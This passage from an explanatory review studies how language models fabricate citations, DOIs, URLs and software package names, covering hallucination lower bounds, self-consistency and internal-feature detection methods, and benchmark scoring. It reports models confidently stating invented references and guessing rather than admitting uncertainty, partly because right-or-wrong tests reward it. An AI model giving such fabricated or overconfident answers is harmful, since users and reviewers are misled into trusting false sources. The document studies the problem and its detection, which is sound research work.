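Publication years are an exception, as their accuracy had almost no correlation with citation counts (0.04). Niimi concludes that years "remain essentially unlearned" and suggests that the model picks a plausible year for the topic instead of recalling the paper's own. But the first version of the study, based on the same records, described the year as a field that the model tended to get right.

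The prompt offers a simpler explanation. It included a sample record to show the required format, and the year in that sample was 2023. All four errors in Niimi's table have that year:

| Paper | Citations | Year given | Actual year | Volume given | Actual volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial networks | 19,612 | 2023 | 2020 | 66 | 63 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 12,218 | 2023 | 2020 | 11 | 33 |
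| Switch Transformers | 3,143 | 2023 | 2022 | 36 | 23 |
| Self-supervised learning | 2,613 | 2023 | 2021 | 163 | 35 |

GPT-4.1 may have copied the sample year. The request for "recent" papers also pushed it towards 2023, as did having to write the year before the title. The wrong year may explain some of the wrong volumes. *Communications of the ACM*, the journal in the first row, published volume 63 in 2020, so volume 66 is correct for 2023.

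The model sometimes wrote years other than 2023, such as 2020 and 2021 in several of the fully correct records. But the field-by-field analysis excluded all 15 correct records, which include the clearest cases of a remembered year. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, the year was right in 95.8% of references with a working identifier and 65.0% of references to real papers without one, so models clearly can learn years. Repeating Niimi's experiment with 2015 in the sample record would show how much the prompt contributed.

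### Interference between similar papers

The first row of the table also contains an error that more repetition might not fix. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. Both papers are very highly cited. GPT-4.1 combined the authors' names, the 2014 title and the 2020 journal, and added a subtitle that neither paper has, "A Review and New Perspectives".

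Niimi thinks the subtitle came from surveys of the same method. Another possible source is "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", a 2013 survey by Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues. Bengio also co-wrote both Goodfellow papers, so if the survey was the source, the model mixed the records of three famous papers that share an author.

A model that writes one token at a time can easily make this mistake. The list of authors fits both Goodfellow papers, so it doesn't determine which title comes next, and the title only weakly determines the journal. Each token can be likely given the text before it, even though the finished citation matches no real paper.

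Smith and colleagues describe interference in terms of signal and noise. A network stores more facts than it has independent directions to represent them, so the facts overlap, and recalling one also brings up traces of others. Repeating a fact strengthens its signal, while a larger network reduces the noise because unrelated facts overlap less. The typical overlap is about 1/√N for N directions, so quadrupling the number of directions halves it. Smith and colleagues say their data fit this account but don't rule out others.

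That estimate applies to unrelated facts. Two papers with the same authors and nearly the same title probably overlap much more, and when both are famous, repetition strengthens both the right record and the competing one. Niimi makes a similar point using Hopfield networks, mathematical models of memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into a false one. He presents this as an analogy, not proof of what happens inside GPT-4.1.

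## How an invented reference, address or identifier is put together

GPT-4.1's garbled Goodfellow reference combined details from famous papers. A model can also write a convincing reference when it has no particular paper to draw on, because each part of a reference makes some continuations much more likely than others.

### One false reference, field by field

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi describes asking GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. He specified the order of the fields, from author and year to journal and page numbers. The model returned a reference to "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora as authors, 2010 as the year, and the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*,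 volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10, as the source.

The cited paper does not exist. The first two surnames come from a real study, the title begins with "RFM and CLV:" as another real title does, and the journal is real. The rest of the title and the numbers are invented.

Niimi doesn't report the probability of each word, but the model plausibly produced the reference as follows. The format is almost certain, because the prompt asks for it and the training text is full of references in the same format. The topic makes the surnames of marketing researchers likely, and "Chitturi" makes names that appear next to it in real bibliographies even more likely. "RFM" comes from the request, and marketers often discuss it together with CLV, or customer lifetime value. Those words make a direct-marketing journal likely. The numbers come last, and they at least fit together, since the first article in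 a volume often starts on page 1.

Once the model has invented a title, no journal or page number can be correct, so it can avoid further errors only by breaking off. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a model is unlikely to do this, because people rarely publish sentences that end with the writer admitting they don't know.

### Combined titles and likely authors

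Agrawal and colleagues asked each model for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then asked in new sessions who had written each work.

Many of the invented titles were combinations of real ones. One was "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". A real paper has the same title except that it ends with "for Grid Computing", and another real one is called simply "Access Control in Cloud Computing". Both real titles contain the words "Access Control", so a model could begin with the first and finish with the second without writing an unlikely word. The researchers acknowledge that this is only one of many possible origins.

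Other titles were simpler to invent. "A survey on" followed by the topic sounds plausible in almost any field. ChatGPT also took a real title, "Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries", and added the subtitle "Technological Challenges and Solutions".

An invented title can then lead the model to name a real author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. Asked three times who wrote it, the model always named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For another invented title, *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, it named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*, in two of three answers. A reader who knows the field might find these references more convincing because the names fit the titles.

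### Why long author lists go wrong

Suppose a paper has six co-authors, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9 as long as the names before it are right. The probability that all six are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53.

With 12 names, the chance of getting every name right falls to 0.28, whereas a journal is only one item to get right. This helps explain why, in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, models that found a real paper nearly always named the right journal but got the full author list right only about half the time.

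A wrong name also makes the next one harder to get right, because the model continues from what it has already written. In one of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 began the author list for the Switch Transformers paper with Noam Shazeer, who is the third and last author, and followed him with four people who did not write it. The model made a much smaller error on the paper on retrieval-augmented generation, where it gave the first six authors correctly but ended a shortened list with Sebastian Riedel, the eleventh of 12, instead of Douwe Kiela, the twelfth.

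For very famous papers, the probability of getting each author's name right must be close to 1. GPT-4.1 correctly listed all 12 authors for the original vision transformer paper, which had more than 75,000 citations. A model would need about 94% accuracy per name to have even a 50% chance of doing this.

### How much of an identifier a model can infer

The DOI standard treats the characters of a DOI as having no meaning, but many publishers follow rules when they create them. The reference list in Kalai and colleagues contains several kinds of DOI, and the table compares some of them with arXiv numbers and PMIDs.

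| Identifier | What the rest of the record suggests | What the model still has to recall |
|---|---|---|
| *Biometrika* article, 10.1093/biomet/40.3-4.237 | Volume 40, issue 3–4, first page 237 | Only the journal's pattern |
| Language-technology conference paper, 10.18653/v1/2024.findings-eacl.62 | Year and conference | The paper's number, 62 |
| *Nature* article, 10.1038/s41586-024-07421-0 | Journal and year | The last six digits |
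| ACM conference paper, 10.1145/3618260.3649777 | The publisher | Two seven-digit numbers |
| arXiv number | Year and month | The last five digits |
| PMID | A rough range, from the date | Nearly all of the number |

A correct *Biometrika* DOI is weak evidence that the model memorized it, because a model can construct the DOI from the article's volume, issue and first page, even if the DOI never appeared in the training text. A correct PMID is much stronger evidence. A tester could ask for both identifiers for the same set of papers to see how much the patterns help.

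A *Biometrika* DOI with a wrongly guessed page number will usually lead nowhere, because few pages are the first page of an article. A conference DOI with the wrong final number may instead lead to another paper from the same conference.

### Web addresses that repeat the title

Many web addresses are also easy to work out. A Wikipedia address ends with the page's title. The address of the USENIX security conference's page for *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) combines the conference's name, the year and the first author's surname.

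Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines*, used GPT-3 to find documents by generating their web addresses. The prompt contained a question, a request for Wikipedia URLs that would have the answer, and the beginning of a Wikipedia address. A program then fetched the pages. When the prompt also included ten worked examples, the first address led to a page containing the answer for 63% to 80% of questions, depending on the question set. The figure for a Google search restricted to Wikipedia was 51% to 61%.

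These figures slightly overstate how well the method works. A page counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in it, and a long page is more likely to contain the right name by chance. The pages GPT-3 chose averaged about 10,000 words, compared with 644 for a typical Wikipedia article.

Some of the addresses were invented. More than 68% were valid in every condition, but the share fell as the researchers requested more addresses per question. For a question about which sea creatures form a group called a "smack", GPT-3 gave ten addresses. The first was the page on jellyfish, the correct answer. Nine of the ten existed, but the last, which ended in "Smack_(group)", did not. It follows Wikipedia's convention of adding a word in brackets to ambiguous titles.

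Deriving addresses from titles explains only some of the results. The method worked many times better on questions about common subjects than uncommon ones, although the naming rule is the same for both. The rule provides the spelling, but the model still has to recall which pages exist. When Ziems and colleagues asked for page titles instead of addresses, the results were significantly worse. They think the URL format itself helps prompt the model for the right kind of information.

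On the open web, where addresses follow no common rule, the results were much worse. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023), in *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, asked seven OpenAI models 1,715 questions and requested sources. The answers contained 2,445 different URLs, and every model gave substantially more bad URLs than good ones. References by title or author were slightly better, with 17 good and 13 bad for GPT-4. The researchers attribute this to words being easier to predict from one another than the arbitrary characters in many addresses. The title and author counts are very small, though, and the test counted any URL as bad if the site took more than two seconds to respond.

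### Invented software packages

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A language model that writes code also writes package names, and it can make them up in much the same way as it makes up the title of a reference.

Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist, and there were 205,474 different invented names. The average share of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

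Models often repeat the same invented package names. Socket, a software security company, describes a test in which researchers selected 500 prompts that had already produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that 43% of the names appeared in all ten runs. A name with a 50% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten only about once in a thousand times, so randomness in the choice of words can't explain the repetition. For these prompts, the false name must be close to the model's most likely answer.

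In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes research by Bar Lanyado, who found that models repeatedly told users to install "huggingface-cli". The real instruction has "huggingface" followed by "cli" in square brackets. The hyphenated version looks like an ordinary package name, and a model trained on many such names could easily produce it. Lanyado published a harmless package under the false name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

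Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The models invented 2,282 names in total. All five invented 104 of these, and 54 of the 104 differed by one character from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that several models may learn the same informal name for a package from tutorials, or that they may apply a naming convention too widely.

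An earlier version of the study counted 127 shared names, but it mistakenly included some from correct code, in which the name a program uses to load a package differs from the name a user needs to install it. Checking package names therefore requires knowing a registry's conventions as well as its contents.

Invented references probably recur in full less often than invented package names, because they are much longer. A package name may contain only two or three words, while a reference has a title, several authors and a string of numbers, each of which can vary between answers.

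### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and Vempala offer a statistical reason why a model trained entirely on true statements would write false ones. They imagine an ideal training set that contains no errors and has at most one fact per document. The facts are arbitrary, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, so those in the training set give no clue to which other statements are true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones, which follow from underlying rules. By this distinction, a PMID is largely arbitrary, while a *Biometrika* DOI is systematic once the model knows the volume, issue and page.

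The simplest form of their bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

The terms are as follows:

- The hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement of the kind in question.
- The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by *n*, the number of documents.
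- Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in real text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Similarly, if a calibrated model generates certain statements with a probability of one in a million each, those statements should each turn up, on average, in about one in a million documents.
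- The next term compares the number of true statements with the number of plausible false ones, which is usually far larger.
- The last term allows for chance and shrinks as the training set grows.

Facts that appear only once in the training set help estimate how many facts are missing from it. The monofact rate is the chance that a document chosen at random from the training set contains a fact that appears in none of the others. A new document is in roughly the same position relative to the training set as the chosen document is to the rest of it, so the monofact rate also estimates the chance that the next document will contain a fact the model has never seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good described in the 1953 *Biometrika* article whose DOI appears in the table above.

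A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to statements outside its training data. Most of those statements are false, and the model can't distinguish them from the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

For example, suppose a training set has a million documents and 200,000 of its facts appear once. Miscalibration is 0.02, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact. The bound is then

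0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 0.17.

At least 17% of the statements the model generates about such facts will be false, even though its training data contained no false ones. Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple, nearly calibrated procedure that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate, so no general lower bound could be much higher.

### Why the bound may not apply to references

References usually appear more than once. Even a paper that nobody cites may be listed on its author's CV, on a university website and in several indexes. If only 5,000 of the facts in the example appeared once, with everything else the same, the monofact rate would be 0.005 and the bound would fall below zero, so it would no longer guarantee any fabrication. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no inherent statistical need for models to invent titles, except perhaps for very recent papers. They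 suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

Weak learning seems a more likely explanation than limited capacity. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a large model has room for every PMID. Chang and colleagues found that models gradually forget what they learned from a passage unless it comes up again soon enough. So a model may fail to learn a reference that appears five times in a huge training set, even though that reference isn't a monofact.

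The bound may also apply to some parts of a reference and not others. Kalai and Vempala allow each type of fact to have its own monofact rate. A title may appear in many places but alongside its PMID in only one. In that case, the bound could require a calibrated model to invent PMIDs without requiring it to invent titles.

### From classification to generation

Kalai, Vempala and two other researchers later developed a more general argument, in which they compare writing a true statement with recognising one. In their "Is-It-Valid" problem, half of the examples are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. The task is to label each one correctly.

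Any language model can do this labelling. If there are *E* possible errors, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and as an error otherwise. The researchers prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *V* is the number of valid statements and *δ* is the model's miscalibration at that threshold.

The proof considers the two ways a label can be wrong. If the model labels an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/*E*. So if it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, it must generate those errors at least a tenth of the time. If it labels a valid statement as an error, it gives that statement a probability of 1/*E* or less. If the model is calibrated, the total probability it gives to such low-probability statements is about right, but the valid ones can account for at most *V*/*E* of that total, so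 the rest goes to errors. The factor of two appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

Take a model that knows nothing about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, and the model labels them all as errors. It is wrong about the valid half of the test, which makes its classification error 1/2. With *δ* = 0, the bound is

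2 × 1/2 − 1/364 ≈ 0.997.

The model's actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

The argument also covers errors outside arbitrary facts. A model may classify statements badly because it is a poor fit for the task, even if the training data contain enough information. This could include references that appear several times in training but are never properly learned. The theorem still links the two kinds of error in such cases, but it doesn't explain why the model failed to learn the reference.

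For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues recover a version of the earlier bound that allows for prompts and for answers of "I don't know". In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. The full theorem subtracts several terms from the 20%. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees a minimum error rate of only about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion.

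The 2025 theorem still improves on the 2023 formula for questions with few possible answers. A birthday has 364 wrong answers for each right one, so the 2023 formula subtracts 300/364, or about 0.82, which usually leaves nothing, while the 2025 theorem subtracts only 2/364. The difference hardly matters for references because there are so many plausible false ones.

### Objections and later work

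Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination isn't inevitable. They give the example of a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know", which would never hallucinate. They claim that a model that makes no such errors must be miscalibrated in their sense. The standard training objective pushes base models towards calibration, but later training can move them away from it, for instance by teaching them to decline to answer. Some errors remain after that training, which the researchers attribute largely to tests that reward guessing.

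Kalai and colleagues argue that writing one word at a time can't be the statistical cause of fabrication, because any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions. They add that people also produce sentences one word at a time. The order of writing may still matter in practice. The false marketing reference seems to suggest that it does, because the model settles on authors before it has a title. Kalai and Vempala also accept that a model with limited computation might start a sentence that it has no factual way to finish.

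The assumptions are a more serious weakness. Real documents contain many facts and some errors, and facts overlap. Kalai and Vempala concede that these complications could put the minimum hallucination rate below their bound. References also follow patterns. A title often suggests the right author, so a model's guesses will sometimes be correct.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested experimentally how hallucination relates to the monofact rate and miscalibration. They considered treating the bound as an equation and estimating exact coefficients for the latter two, but the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they rely only on the general relationship. A monofact rate of 10% in a real training set would not be enough to predict how often a model will hallucinate.

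*Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind the bound. The simplest version assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to come up. Without that assumption, the error term grows with the training set until the bound guarantees nothing. This is a bigger problem for facts with few plausible alternatives than for references. The paper also distinguishes showing that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from showing how often it does, and derives new lower bounds on the rate.

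To apply any of these results to references, researchers would have to count the titles, and the pairs of title and identifier, that appear exactly once in a real training set. Outsiders can do that only for models whose developers publish the training data.

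## Whether a model can tell its real references from its invented ones

Outsiders can rarely count how often a title appears in a model's training data, but they can ask the model about the title. If its answers about real references differ from its answers about invented ones, a user could filter out many fakes without checking a catalogue, and a developer could train the model to leave out invented references.

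### Calibration

In a hypothetical example, a model gives 1,000 references and states how confident it is that each one is real. A tester then looks them all up.

| Stated confidence | References | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 20% |

This model is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches the share of real references in every row. Even so, 400 of its 1,000 references are fake. Calibration makes these errors easier to manage, because a user can keep only the references in the top row, of which 360 are real and 40 are fake.

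A model can also be calibrated without helping readers tell real references from invented ones. If it assigns 60% confidence to each of 1,000 references and 600 are real, its confidence is correct on average but is the same for the real and invented ones. A third model might assign 90% confidence to every reference and also have 600 real ones. All three models are equally accurate, and the usual measures distinguish them as follows.

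| Measure | Varied confidence | Always 60% | Always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real references | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.156 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| AUC | 0.825 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Calibration error is the gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of references that are real, averaged over all the references. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a real reference and 0 for a fake. A lower Brier score is better, and the score improves both when the confidence is accurate and when the confidence separates real references from fakes.

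AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures only how well a model's confidence separates real references from fake ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real reference has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen fake one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged.

Calibration in this sense concerns the answer to a question, whereas Kalai and Vempala's bound concerns the probability a model gives to whole statements. Training can affect the two differently. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the base model had a calibration error of 0.007 on multiple-choice questions. The error rose to 0.074 after the further training that turned the model into an assistant. Even the higher figure is small, but choosing between four given answers is much easier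 for a model than judging whether a title it has just written is real.

### Agrawal and colleagues' experiment

In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether models could recognise their own invented titles. They had each of six models write 1,000 titles on computer science topics, then searched the web for an exact match to each. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%. The three Llama 2 models invented between 66.2% and 76.7%.

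The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. One was to ask directly whether the paper existed. They used three versions of this question: a plain one, one with a note that a language model had produced the title, and one that included other generated titles for comparison. The model answered each version ten times, and the title's score was the share of answers containing "yes".

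An indirect question asks who wrote the paper. The model answered it in three separate sessions, so that no answer could influence another. It then compared the lists in pairs and estimated from 0 to 100% how much the names overlapped. The average overlap was the score, and a reply without a list of authors counted as zero. The idea comes from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask what a suspect was holding rather than whether it was a gun.

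One title shows why the two methods can disagree. Asked whether "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, the model answered yes. Asked who wrote it, it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. The title sounds like a paper that somebody must have written, which is enough for a "yes", but it doesn't lead to one set of authors. (Rao and Yehudayoff did write a textbook called *Communication Complexity and Applications*.)

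For GPT-4, the plain direct question and the indirect question worked about equally well, with AUCs of 0.887 and 0.878. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Averaging both kinds of score gave the best results for every model. The checks worked poorly on GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models.

An AUC of 0.887 is well above chance, but it leaves many errors. A stricter cut-off on the score removes more fakes but also more real papers. The indirect question is especially likely to reject real papers, because a model may recall a real title but not its authors. The direct and indirect checks together need about 36 extra answers per title. The researchers called this impractically expensive, although their checks of GPT-4 cost about $74 for 1,000 titles, or seven cents each.

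Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can be said to "know" when it is hallucinating a reference, and that the fault may lie more in how it generates text than in its training. The first claim is reasonable if "know" means only that the weights hold some information about which titles are real. The second is less certain, because nearly half of GPT-4's titles were invented. A perfect filter would only shorten the list, and supplying real papers to replace the invented ones would take better training or a search.

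### Invented titles close to real ones

The indirect check fails when an invented title resembles a real one. In all three answers, GPT-4 credited its invented operations research textbook to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook it resembles. The title therefore passed, and asking more times would not have helped.

The researchers examined 30 titles from GPT-4 and 30 from ChatGPT that had no web match. One title in each group had a perfect overlap score. ChatGPT's was the digital libraries title to which it had added a subtitle. GPT-4's was "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach". The researchers matched it to a different book on the same method, but GPT-4's title differs by only one word from *Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Method*, which Springer published in 2014. The check counted GPT-4's title as real, and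 a reader looking for the book would probably have accepted it too.

The check therefore measures whether the model consistently names the same authors for a title. This is a good sign of whether the work exists, provided the title doesn't closely resemble that of another work. If an invented title resembles a real one, consistent answers show only that the model recalls the real work. Asking for the year or journal might not help, because the model could give the real work's details for those too.

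A 2026 result suggests that judging references from memory is still hard. In the *CiteAnchor* comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna without search caught only about a quarter of the fake references. Unlike in the 2023 experiment, the references came from manuscripts rather than the model's own output, and most of the fakes were real works with wrong details, which are the hardest kind to catch from memory.

### Agreement between repeated answers

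Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (his birthday is in autumn). A user would have no reason to doubt any one of these dates without seeing the others.

Semantic entropy turns this into a number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described it in a 2024 *Nature* article, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A program asks the same question several times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning, so that "Hillier and Lieberman" and "F. S. Hillier and G. J. Lieberman" fall into one group. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

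semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the model names the authors of a book ten times. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. High entropy is a warning that the model is making the answer up.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats every difference in wording as a different answer, scored 0.691. The models dated from around 2023, and the questions covered trivia, biomedicine and simple arithmetic, not references. Applying semantic entropy to author lists would need some care because it groups answers by meaning. It would treat two lists that share five of six names as different answers, while Agrawal and colleagues' overlap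 score would count them as nearly the same.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects only arbitrary errors, the kind that change from one answer to the next. If a model repeats the same wrong answer, its answers have an entropy of zero, so the invented operations research book would pass this test too. The tests of software package names showed that some inventions recur this way.

### Agreement between models

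In his 2026 audit of newer models, Naser tested whether agreement between answers helps identify real references. His software confirmed 28.6% of the titles that appeared in only one of a model's three answers to the same question, and 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two. The pattern was similar for agreement between different models.

| Models that gave the title | Share confirmed as real |
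|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 91.8% |
| 4 | 92.1% |
| 5 or more | 97% |

The figure is 95.6% for three or more models combined, but most of the gain comes from the second model. Naser's explanation is that invented references vary at random, while real ones are anchored in the training data.

The filter looks better than it is, partly because his matching rule rejects many real papers whose titles the models got slightly wrong. A garbled title is also unlikely to appear in a second model's answer, so some of the titles that only one model gave belong to real papers. He also doesn't make clear whether these figures include the candidate-pool responses. If they do, some of the agreement is trivial, because the models were choosing from the same list of real papers.

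Models from the same developer also agree more often than others. Naser measured the overlap between two models as the number of titles both gave, divided by the number that either gave. It was 0.54 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano but between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs. If two related models learned from similar data, their agreement is not independent evidence that a reference is real. Even unrelated models can invent the same thing, as Churilov found with package names.

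The most important objection is that requiring models to agree favors famous works. Suppose three models recall papers independently, and each has a 90% chance of naming a landmark paper and a 10% chance of naming an obscure but relevant one. All three will name the landmark paper 73% of the time. They will all name the obscure one only 0.1% of the time, so the filter removes it almost as reliably as it removes a fake.

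Naser's data fit this account, since the real works named by the models he tested had median citation counts several times the norm for their fields. A filter based on agreement would skew the list further toward highly cited works. That is useful to someone who wants a few safe references for an introduction, but much less so for a literature review, where the writer probably knows the landmark papers already and needs help with the rest.

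### Signals inside the model

All these checks rely on a model's answers, but researchers with access to the model's weights can also look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues did this with Google's open Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, which split that activity into many components, ideally with one recognisable meaning each.

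The researchers asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and sorted them by whether the model could state correct facts about them. Some components were active mainly when the model read a name it could answer questions about, and others mainly when it read an unfamiliar one. To test whether these components affect behaviour, the researchers artificially strengthened them. Strengthening an "unknown" component made the chat model decline questions about names it knew, while strengthening a "known" component made it answer questions about unfamiliar names with made-up facts.

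The researchers found the components using autoencoders trained on the base model, the version that existed before chat training. This suggests that the base model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that later training linked this distinction to refusals.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, components that lead the model to decline are active by default, and "known answer" components, which respond to familiar names, suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they activated the "known answer" components for Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

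In one case, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it answered that it could not name one with confidence. Karpathy's name activated the "known answer" components strongly enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model did not recall which papers he had written. When the researchers suppressed some of those components, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

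The signal in this case is about the person even though the question is about the paper, so a famous name can switch off the refusal, and the model then supplies a plausible title. Near-miss titles might pass the consistency checks for the same reason, if most of their words are familiar enough for the model to treat the title as known, but neither study tested this.

A single case doesn't show how often the mechanism causes invented references. The Anthropic researchers also say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The studies do explain how a model can hold evidence that it lacks an answer and still give one. The evidence may not reach the part of the calculation that decides whether to answer, or a stronger signal may override it.

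### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Further training can strengthen or weaken the tendency to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests weaken it. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns zero. A model that always guesses when unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical model that declines. Developers who train or choose models by such scores will end up with models that guess.

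A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The term *pt* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

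*p* > *t*.

The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. Setting *t* = 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, which has no penalty for wrong answers, so the model should always guess.

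Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. A student who will look up every reference might accept *t* = 0.5. A lawyer who might file the reference unchecked would want a threshold closer to 0.99, where one invented case cancels out the points from 99 real ones.

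OpenAI's blog post about the paper shows how much the scoring matters by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns below give the scores per 100 questions for the same answers under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
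| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the older o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With any substantial penalty, it scores far lower. But GPT-5-thinking-mini also scores below zero at both thresholds, so it would have done better to decline every question. It declined far more often than o4-mini but was still overconfident when it answered.

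Penalty scoring only helps if a model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every invented reference will answer at almost any confidence threshold. The penalties for these wrong answers lower its score, which gives developers a reason to reduce its overconfidence.

### AA-Omniscience

The best-known test that penalizes wrong answers comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models without search access 6,000 questions in law, health, software, business, science and the humanities. They told the models that they should answer only if confident and that declining was better than a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the implied threshold is *t* = 0.5.

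The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer. This rate is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong, which can be very different. Some figures in the table are calculated from the others and are approximate.

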